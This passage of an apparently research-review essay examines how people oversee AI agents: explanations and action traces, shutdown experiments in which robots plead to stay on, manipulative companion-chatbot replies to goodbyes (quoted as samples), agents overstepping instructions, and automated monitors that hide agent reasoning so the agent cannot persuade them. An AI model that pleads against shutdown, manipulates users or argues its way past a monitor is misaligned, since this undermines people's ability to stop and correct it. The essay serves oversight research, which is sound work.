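But highlighting words at random also raised accuracy in that experiment, by 7 points, even though random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake. The most likely reason is that people followed the AI more when its advice appeared to come with support, and the AI was usually right. Most of the apparent benefit of the real highlights may have arisen the same way. If so, they would lower accuracy when the AI is wrong, which is when an overseer needs to object.

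Reading an explanation closely can also lead people into error. For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. The participants rarely noticed when an explanation did not contain the answer to a question, and instead guessed at how the explanation worked. Four assumed that if a factor had counted against an applicant, raising its value would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a ranked list of factors cannot establish this. Seeing further explanations did not reliably correct the participants' mistakes. In a later test with 316 people, a chatbot that told them what an explanation could not show helped them recognise unsupported conclusions, but the test measured understanding, not whether people caught the AI's errors.

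### Action traces

Guo and colleagues' result about the ideal decision-maker depends on the assumption that the person sees everything the AI saw, but an agent's overseer usually doesn't. If the invoice agent has phoned the supplier, its report of the call gives the bookkeeper new information. Explanations of an agent's work can therefore help more than highlights on a beer review, though they are also much longer.

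*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of action traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, people used the ordinary trace while the agent worked on several tasks at once. Their final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. People complained that the trace was long and repetitive. One saw that the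 agent was not on the official website but trusted it anyway.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three shorter displays and asked 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, whether the answer to a finished task was correct. One display was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a short text with links to the evidence. The third was a checklist of what a correct answer required, along with the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

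The final study recruited 12 new people and compared the ordinary trace with an interface that linked the checklist and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Each person judged two right answers and two wrong ones with each interface. This design separately measures how often people caught wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones, and both can be counted from the published figures.

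| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Ordinary trace (final study) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Checklist linked to trace (final study) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 0 of 24 (0%) |

The first three rows are hard to compare because each display came with different tasks. Several people who accepted wrong answers said that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical, and a sensible plan can make a badly executed step harder to notice. The flowchart, which emphasised the process, had the lowest catch rate.

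In the final study, people caught the same number of errors with the new interface as with the ordinary trace. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because there were two fewer false stops. With the new interface, people took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. When they missed one, they were more confident in their wrong judgment, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

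The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Hossain and colleagues built their screen, which did raise the catch rate, from records the agent did not write. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the source of the information is an obvious possible reason for their different results.

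### What 12 people can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as effect sizes. The time taken to find an error differed by 41 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 0.67, and the correction for small samples reduces this to 0.65. The effect size is negative (−0.65) because people were faster.

| Measure in the final study | g | 95% interval |
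|---|---|---|
| Time taken, when people caught an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, when people missed an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval gives roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study was too small to determine whether the interface improves accuracy, reduces it or has no effect. The interval for time includes zero, so even the faster error finding could be due to chance. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and the effect could be anything from negligible to very large.

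If people catch 13 of 24 errors (54%), the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The range is probably wider, because each person contributed two of the 24 judgements. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 70%, a study would need about 140 judgements of wrong answers with each interface, or around 70 people making two each.

A study with 12 participants can reveal how people go wrong, such as by treating a reasonable-looking process as evidence of a correct answer, but it can't reliably measure how often overseers in general do so. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that their study had little statistical power. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

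### Plans

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of overseeing agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies built around a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. In the stop-rate formula, plans seem to have lowered the share of harmful actions (p) more than they raised the catch rate (h).

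That is still a benefit, since nobody needs to catch a harmful action that never happens. But a fall in harmful payments after a firm introduces plans does not show that its bookkeeper has become more vigilant. Chen and colleagues found that people's interventions depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. Their measure of successful intervention is close to a catch rate, but it does not show how often people interrupt an agent needlessly.

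Grunde-McLaughlin et al. report that He et al. (2025) found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately, that is, to rely on it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

Watching a plan and its execution together is also demanding. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as default settings that work against the user. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising the agent. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its live actions on the other.

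### Errors that show and errors that don't

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check finished work when nothing signals a problem. Each of 36 participants completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment identified the problem. In the last two, it had a defect that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

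People easily recognised the defects that made a check fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the hidden defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A failed check, like the maze route that crosses a wall, takes almost no effort to notice. To find a hidden defect, participants had to read the code closely or invent their own tests. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed one and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

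Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions performed. This fits Berger and colleagues' argument about feedback, but practice could explain some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

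Everyone in this study had the same kind of agent, so the study cannot show whether better explanations would have helped people catch more defects. Dissanayake and colleagues also focus on defects that people fixed or missed, so their results provide little evidence about needless objections to correct code.

Errors were common in all these experiments. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, 20% of the mazes, and half the questions in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study. At work, a bookkeeper might see only one fraudulent invoice in fifty. If people check when the chance of an error times the benefit of catching it exceeds the effort of checking, then lowering the error rate from 20% to 2% makes each check worth a tenth as much, unless a missed error also does more harm. An explanation that was just easy enough to check in the laboratory would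 then have to take a tenth of the effort for people to check it at work.

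## Experiments in which people decide whether to switch a machine off

In most experiments on AI errors, people accept or reject one answer at a time. Switching the machine off is a bigger step. If the bookkeeper refuses the roofing payment, the invoice agent moves on to the next bill, but shutting the agent down halfway through a batch stops the rest of the work too. Few experiments have measured whether people will switch a machine off, and the best-known ones used small robots that begged to stay on.

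### Robots that object

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann et al., 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week of activities with it and played a question game, supposedly to test a new algorithm. In the social version, Nao joked and talked about itself. In the functional version, it only recorded the answers and moved on. A voice from a loudspeaker then told the participant, who was alone with the robot, that they could switch it off if they liked. For half the participants, the experimenters had the robot object, "No! Please do not switch me off!", and say it was afraid of the dark.

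Of the 43 people who heard the robot object, 13 left it on (30%), compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection (2%). With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 43 percentage points. The friendly conversation had no significant effect. According to The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018), about a quarter of the 21 people who heard the objection from the social robot left it on, which implies that about a third of the 22 who heard it from the functional robot did.

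Most people switched the robot off, but some hesitated first. The table shows the average wait among those who switched it off.

| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Social conversation | 6.2 s | 5.1 s |
| Functional conversation | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |

Horstmann and co-authors think the outburst puzzled people most when the robot had shown no feelings before. Waiting times in that group varied widely (standard deviation 15.4 seconds), so a few very slow people may account for much of the average. People with strongly negative attitudes to robots waited about equally long whether or not the robot objected.

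The researchers asked the 14 people who left the robot on why they had done so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Three pointed out that the choice was theirs, two hoped to go on interacting, two feared doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the robot's objection. Nobody had a practical reason to choose either way, since the robot's work was over and it posed no danger. The experiment can therefore measure a stop rate but not a catch rate or a false-stop rate.

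*Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) made switching off seem more drastic. Participants spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with a robot called iCat, which gave either clever or poor suggestions in either an agreeable or a disagreeable manner. The instructions warned that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told participants to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

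All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off anyway. They took an average of 34.5 seconds with the agreeable, intelligent robot and 11.8 seconds with the disagreeable, unintelligent one. The other two groups averaged 15.3 and 17.7 seconds. Each group had only 8 to 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise interpreting the results with great care. Because the robot begged in every group, the experiment can't show whether begging had any effect. Participants may all have complied because they were told to switch the robot off, whereas Horstmann's had a choice. Hesitation could still matter with an AI agent, which might complete several payments in half a minute.

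In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (2014), Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had robots object to carrying out an order, rather than to stopping. Twenty-seven students ordered a robot to knock down towers of cans, one of which another robot had just built. When first told to topple that tower, the robot said that the other robot had just built it. At the second order it added that the builder had worked hard, at the third it begged and made sobbing noises, and at the fourth it obeyed. Eleven of the 14 students with a wheeled robot and 9 of the 13 with a humanoid one eventually had the tower knocked down, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

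Everyone heard the protest, so this experiment tested the effect of the robot's appearance, not the effect of protesting. The students who spared the tower didn't rate the robot as more like a person than the others did, but they were much less inclined to think that it was supposed to knock the tower down. They answered that question after deciding what to do, so they may have been justifying their choice.

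### Pleas, empty reasons and informative reasons

The protest in Briggs and colleagues' script starts with facts and ends with sobbing. An overseer needs to treat these differently. Suppose the bookkeeper is about to shut down the invoice agent, and it responds in one of three ways:

- a plea, such as "Please don't shut me down"
- an empty reason, such as "Let me continue, because I have payments to make"
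- an informative reason, such as "I called the supplier on the number in your records, and they confirmed the new account"

A message is informative if the agent would be less likely to give it when stopping is the right decision. In terms of odds,

odds that the payment is genuine, after the message = odds before × P(message | genuine) / P(message | fraudulent)

Suppose one in five payments like this one is fraudulent, so the odds that it is genuine are 4 to 1. If the agent reports a confirming call for 90% of genuine payments and 5% of fraudulent ones, the fraction is 18 and its report raises the odds to 72 to 1. If the agent begs before every shutdown, or reports a phone call every time whether or not it made one, the fraction is 1 and the bookkeeper learns nothing.

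An AI system's plea to be kept running can look like an informative reason. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a guide for judging how a language model responds when a user considers shutting down or replacing an AI system. Under this guide, a response is misaligned if it raises practical-sounding objections, such as the risk of the transition or the loss of institutional memory, to keep the system running. But replacing a system can be risky, so the wording alone doesn't show whether an objection is a plea or an informative reason. A better test would be to ask the model about several replacements, some risky and some easy, and see whether it raises the same objections to all of them.

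### Whether any reason will do

The idea that people respond to the mere form of a reason comes from an experiment at a library photocopier. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), a stranger approached 120 people who were about to start copying and asked to go first. The stranger gave no reason, an empty or "placebic" one ("because I have to make copies"), or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The researchers counted the favour as small if the stranger had fewer pages than the other person, and large if more.

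| Agreed to the request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

In these data, an empty reason works as well as a real one only for small favours, though popular accounts often leave out that limit. Only 46 people were asked for a small favour. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the rise from 60% to 93% has a standard error of 14 percentage points, which makes the rise just over twice its standard error. The researchers could also have made many other comparisons. He thinks the data are too noisy to support any firm conclusion.

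Gelman also discusses Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In its first study, with 82 people, strangers who said they didn't want to wait got less help than strangers who said they felt really sick, so people had evidently listened to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. If empty reasons do work, they probably work best on small, habitual decisions, such as the dozens of approvals the bookkeeper gives each day.

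Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, adapted the photocopier wording for a robot. Their 240 online participants followed a guide robot that took an obviously roundabout route through a simulated office to a meeting room. When an emergency then began, a crowd ran one way while the robot pointed the other and displayed one of four messages.

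| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Adding the empty reason raised compliance by 3 points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 12-point fall to an 18-point rise. Nayyar and colleagues say in their abstract that even uninformative messages make people more likely to follow, a stronger claim than this comparison supports. The message about the closest exit doubled compliance compared with the plain request, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

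People therefore seem to respond to a reason's content, not only to the word "because". But the robot's claim gave them no good ground for following it, since the two exits were equally far away, and the robot had just led them around in a figure of eight. Participants couldn't check the reason, so they could judge only whether it sounded informative. In a second experiment with 116 people, 39% followed the robot when given a much longer explanation, compared with 42% when given the short one, and those who read the longer one took about seven seconds longer to get out.

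### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

Saying goodbye to a companion chatbot is a mild form of switching a machine off, and many companies that sell such chatbots earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected six apps' replies to 1,200 goodbyes. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. For example, a chatbot might complain that the user was leaving too soon or ignore the goodbye. The sixth, a wellness app, gave no manipulative replies.

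In an experiment to measure the effect of a bot's replies to a goodbye, 1,161 people chatted with the bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 s | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 s | 0.9 |
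| "You're leaving already?" | 43 s | 1.0 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 s | 1.5 |
| "No, you're not going" (after grabbing the user's arm, in words) | 63 s | 1.6 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 s | 3.6 |

Every appeal kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. Of the appeals, the plea kept them for the shortest time and the hint of something unsaid for the longest. The hint worked by making people curious. Other replies made people angry enough to answer back, which led to more messages but not to longer stays. Guilt explained none of the effects, although people may feel little guilt towards a bot they met 15 minutes earlier. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after an appeal, 75% of the people repeated that they were leaving, though many answered politely.

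These appeals mostly delayed people's departure and did not change their minds. The delay could matter to an overseer, and the most effective message resembles something a useful agent might legitimately write. A bookkeeper who has learned that the agent's reasons are worth reading will want to know what the "one more thing" is. Where a pause does no harm, pausing the agent before reading the message would be safer.

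### Reasons that carry information

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) tested truthful and relevant reasons. In their online simulation, a scout robot inspected buildings and declared each one safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear before going in. Entering a dangerous building without the gear meant restarting the mission. One version of the robot was always right, and another had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. The robot gave either its verdict alone, its verdict with a confidence figure ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or its verdict with its sensor readings. When the camera missed something, the other sensors' readings could conflict with the camera's, so wrong verdicts tended to come with lower confidence.

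Across both robots, the 140 participants followed the advice about equally often with or without reasons (86% and 84%). But they made the correct decision about 90% of the time with reasons and 83% without, and this gain came from the faulty robot. Overruling a robot's advice is not the same as switching it off, but the figures allow a rough estimate of the catch and false-stop rates. If the advice is wrong in a share p of cases, people follow it in a share C and decide correctly in a share A, then

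h = ½ + (A − C) / 2p

f = 1 − (A + C − p) / 2(1 − p)

Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7%, which gives these results for the faulty robot:

| What the faulty robot gave | People | Advice overruled | Correct decisions | Catch rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 31 | 26% | 72% | 43% | 22% |
| Verdict and confidence | 19 | 15% | 92% | 72% | 4% |
| Verdict and sensor readings | 18 | 19% | 87% | 66% | 9% |

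When given reasons, people caught more of the faulty robot's mistakes and rejected much less of its good advice, so they overruled it less often overall. The drop in interventions alone could have been mistaken for complacency. The last two columns are approximate, because people who restarted a mission may have faced a different share of wrong verdicts. With the flawless robot, reasons made no significant difference.

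People rated the faulty robot that gave confidence figures almost as trustworthy as the flawless one, at 6.15 and 6.18 on a seven-point scale. They also felt that they understood its decisions, although a confidence figure doesn't show how the robot reached them. Wang and colleagues generated the robot's reasons from its calculations, so the reasons were sure to match them, but a language model's statement that it is 78% confident may not reflect how it reached its answer.

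An explanation can also change how closely people watch a machine. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), 60 people played the computer game Snake while a small robot crossed a map beside them. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered certain squares. Half were told that its programmers had meant it to avoid those squares. On the first two of the three maps, the people told this played Snake more actively and lost less often, which suggests that they paid less attention to the robot. The difference had disappeared by the third map, and the explanation had no significant effect over the three maps combined.

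The explanation didn't affect how quickly people reported the robot's errors either. But each trip took only about a minute and contained at most one error, which was easy to see. An overseer looking for subtler errors might miss more of them after a reassuring explanation. Pressing the button also recorded the error but did not stop the robot.

Some decisions leave hardly any time for reasons. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how drivers respond to suggestions from an automated car, such as to brake or overtake. They first asked 315 people how much they would gain or lose from each combination of suggestion and response. If the car's suggestions are right in a share p of cases, a response is worth

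p·G + (1 − p)·G′

where G is the perceived gain when the suggestion is right and G′ the perceived gain when it is wrong. In two simulator studies with 54 people each, drivers who had more than 3.5 seconds came close to choosing the response with the highest value. With less time, they tended towards simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a collision, whatever the car suggested. Zhang and colleagues varied the car's accuracy and the time available, not its explanations, but a driver with three seconds could hardly use an explanation that took five seconds to hear.

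Being able to decide may matter more to people than hearing reasons. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025), a robot approached a line that marked each person's personal space. It either asked permission to cross or crossed without asking, and either explained why it needed to come closer or did not. People trusted the robot more when they could decide whether it crossed, while the explanation made no significant difference. The study measured trust, not refusals, and with 20 participants it could easily have missed a modest effect.

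### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied truthful explanations from a capable AI agent and counted how often people shut it down. Hossain and colleagues came close with their approval screens, but separate software rather than the agent supplied the facts, and participants judged single actions instead of deciding whether to end a run. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to different systems for giving an agent permission, but did not vary the reasons people received. Those who had to approve each action approved 96 of the 238 requests in which the agent overstepped its remit, so they caught about 60%.

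The invoice agent could serve for a suitable experiment. Researchers would first let it complete many runs in a simulated firm and note which ones did harm, since otherwise nobody would know whether a stopped run would have gone wrong. They would then replay the runs to bookkeepers, pausing before each payment. The bookkeeper could let the agent continue, refuse the payment or shut the agent down. All groups would see the same runs with different messages:

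| Group | Message that comes with each payment |
|---|---|
| Control | None, only the proposed payment |
| Plea | A request not to stop the agent |
| Empty reason | A request to continue because the payment needs processing |
| Informative reason | What the agent checked, what it found and what it left unchecked |

Comparing the empty reason with the control would show whether giving any reason changes behaviour, and comparing the informative reason with the empty one would show what the content adds. The informative messages would have to be true even in harmful runs. They would also have to include awkward facts, such as that the agent never called the supplier, because an agent that could leave these out could mislead the bookkeeper using only true statements.

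Replays keep the share of harmful runs the same for every group, so any difference in how often the groups stop the agent must come from the bookkeepers. Researchers would need a separate test with live agents to find out whether having to give reasons makes an agent behave better.

Researchers could score the decisions as *ReplayRCA* (2026) does. It tests AI supervisors, not people, and penalises them both for interrupting an agent that would have succeeded and for letting one make a mistake. The bookkeepers' pay could depend on both kinds of error. For each group, researchers would report the stop rate, catch rate and false-stop rate, counting refusals and shutdowns separately. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends also measuring time, mental load and outcomes after an intervention.

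The experiment would have to be large. If the catch rate is 60% without reasons, the researchers would need about 360 harmful runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. If one run in ten is harmful and each bookkeeper reviews 20 runs, they would need about 180 people per group, or 720 across the four groups, and somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If only one run in fifty is harmful, which may be closer to ordinary work, each person would have to review 100 runs.

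## How often people stop AI agents in everyday use

The largest counts of people stopping AI agents come from products already in use. These records cover far more decisions than any laboratory study, but nobody randomly assigned users to see more or less explanation, and usually nobody checked afterwards which actions were harmful. Most of the records concern programming agents, and many come from Anthropic, which sells one.

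### Single actions and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests to take a single action, such as running a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

A request to approve a single action gives the user very little explanation. An example in Anthropic's documentation consists of a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a notice that it requires approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval requests across agent products. Plans and previews of file changes give the most information, and the most common type, a bare one-line command, gives the least.

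Users refuse plans, which come with more explanation, at thirteen times the rate they refuse single actions. The explanation may give them something to object to, and Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users examine plans more closely. But plans and single actions differ in other ways that could also explain the gap.

Users have stronger opinions about plans than about individual actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone may reject a good plan because they would rather build something else. Users also see a plan before the work starts, so rejecting it wastes none of that work. And because one plan can cover many actions, they have fewer plans than actions to read.

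Users often reject a plan in order to revise it. In interviews, developers described going back and forth with an agent, questioning its choices until they were satisfied with the plan. Users would reject 39% of plans without abandoning any tasks if they sent back about two drafts for every three plans they finally approved. They can also correct an agent by refusing a single action. A user who answers "No" can attach a comment, which Claude takes as the reason for the refusal before it continues. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and rejecting a whole approach.

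Neither figure measures the share of harmful actions that users stop. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a user with perfect judgement would refuse only that one. Actual users refuse 30, so at least 29 of those refusals would prevent no harm. A 97% approval rate would be quite reasonable in that case, but alarming if one action in ten were harmful. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. The rise since then could mean that users have become less careful, that the agent proposes fewer bad actions, or that different actions now require approval.

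The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions that users have exempted from review. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Counting those actions as approvals would raise the rate.

Anthropic could test whether explanations matter by showing randomly chosen users a fuller description of the same command. Without such a test, we can't tell whether explanations have a large effect on the gap between 3% and 39% or none.

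### One dangerous command

Anthropic studied whether people notice a harmful request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did no harm.

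Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. With a sample this large, the true rate for such testers is probably between 12% and 16%. Anthropic also ran its automated check, a language model that decides whether an action may go ahead, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them (89%). The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
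|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If they had reviewed everything the check let through, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a person who clicks through requests adds little as a second check.

The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like habituation, the loss of attention that comes with repetition. Salerno and colleagues note that it is familiar from research on browser warnings. But Anthropic does not say how it chose when to make the swap. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, part of the fall would be due to differences between testers rather than habituation.

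Anthropic also does not say what explanation came with the command. If the testers saw the ordinary format, they had the command and a one-line description, which would have warned them if it was accurate or misled them if it sounded routine. The study did not compare different explanations, so it can't show whether a better one would have helped. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who had only a short description of each action caught 45% of the unsafe ones, but half of the actions there were unsafe. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary work.

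Anthropic's article doesn't report how often the testers stopped the agent unnecessarily. The testers also had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk, so they may have been less careful.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It used the study to justify making automated review the default in Claude Code from 14 August 2026, and it advertises that the change lets the agent work longer without interruption. The comparison also favours the check because it used clearly dangerous commands, which Anthropic built the check to block. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that automated review is safer than constant requests for approval, but he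 wanted more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker than the tester study's. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose the mode themselves, and a language model graded the harm. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the systems flagged automated sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, this detected harm would be more common among automated sessions overall.

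### Approving without reading

Independent studies also find that people approve many actions without examining them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. The survey covered seven types of action, such as reading passwords or changing a live system, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review.

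General carelessness does not seem to explain this. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long they had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness makes people less careful, but it gives little reason to think an on-screen warning would lead them to review actions more closely.

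Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what the agent changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. However, conscientious developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to withhold approval, and most other reviewing habits had no clear connection with approvals.

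An approval request that shows only a command may not tell the user what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The study argues that frequent, uninformative requests lead people to turn the requests off. It covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often poor requests lead to harm.

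People can write their own rules in advance instead of answering repeated requests. In the one experiment that compared these approaches, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Salerno and colleagues report in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that the rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer.

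### An automated overseer that never sees the agent's reasons

Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, even though Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes everything else the agent writes, along with the results its tools return, so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call", for example by claiming that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier.

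When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the tool results, the check became worse at catching cases where the agent had overstepped. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. The test added both kinds of text at once, so it can't show how much of the decline came from the agent's explanations.

Hiding them means the check has no way to distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up, such as when the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a proposed code change, does not obviously permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

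The same design would only partly suit the bookkeeper's payments. A check that ignored the agent's arguments could not be misled by its claim that the supplier is long-standing and trusted. But the check would also have no evidence that the agent had phoned the supplier unless separate software had recorded the call. Anthropic also notes that reading an agent's reasoning can expose bad intentions behind actions that look harmless, which its check would let through.

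### Automatic approval and interruptions

An overseer can let an agent work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that as Claude Code users gain experience, they approve actions automatically more often and also interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Newer users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the next time it stops.

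Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve actions one by one and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary. If so, fewer refusals would not mean oversight had weakened.

The change of mode is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions, though. Suppose people interrupt a share m of turns when they approve actions by hand and a share a when approval is automatic, and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. For the move from 20% to 40% automatic approval to produce the whole rise,

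0.8m + 0.2a = 5%

0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

which gives m = 1% and a = 21%. People would have to interrupt automatic sessions about 21 times as often as manual ones. That is possible, but something else probably contributes.

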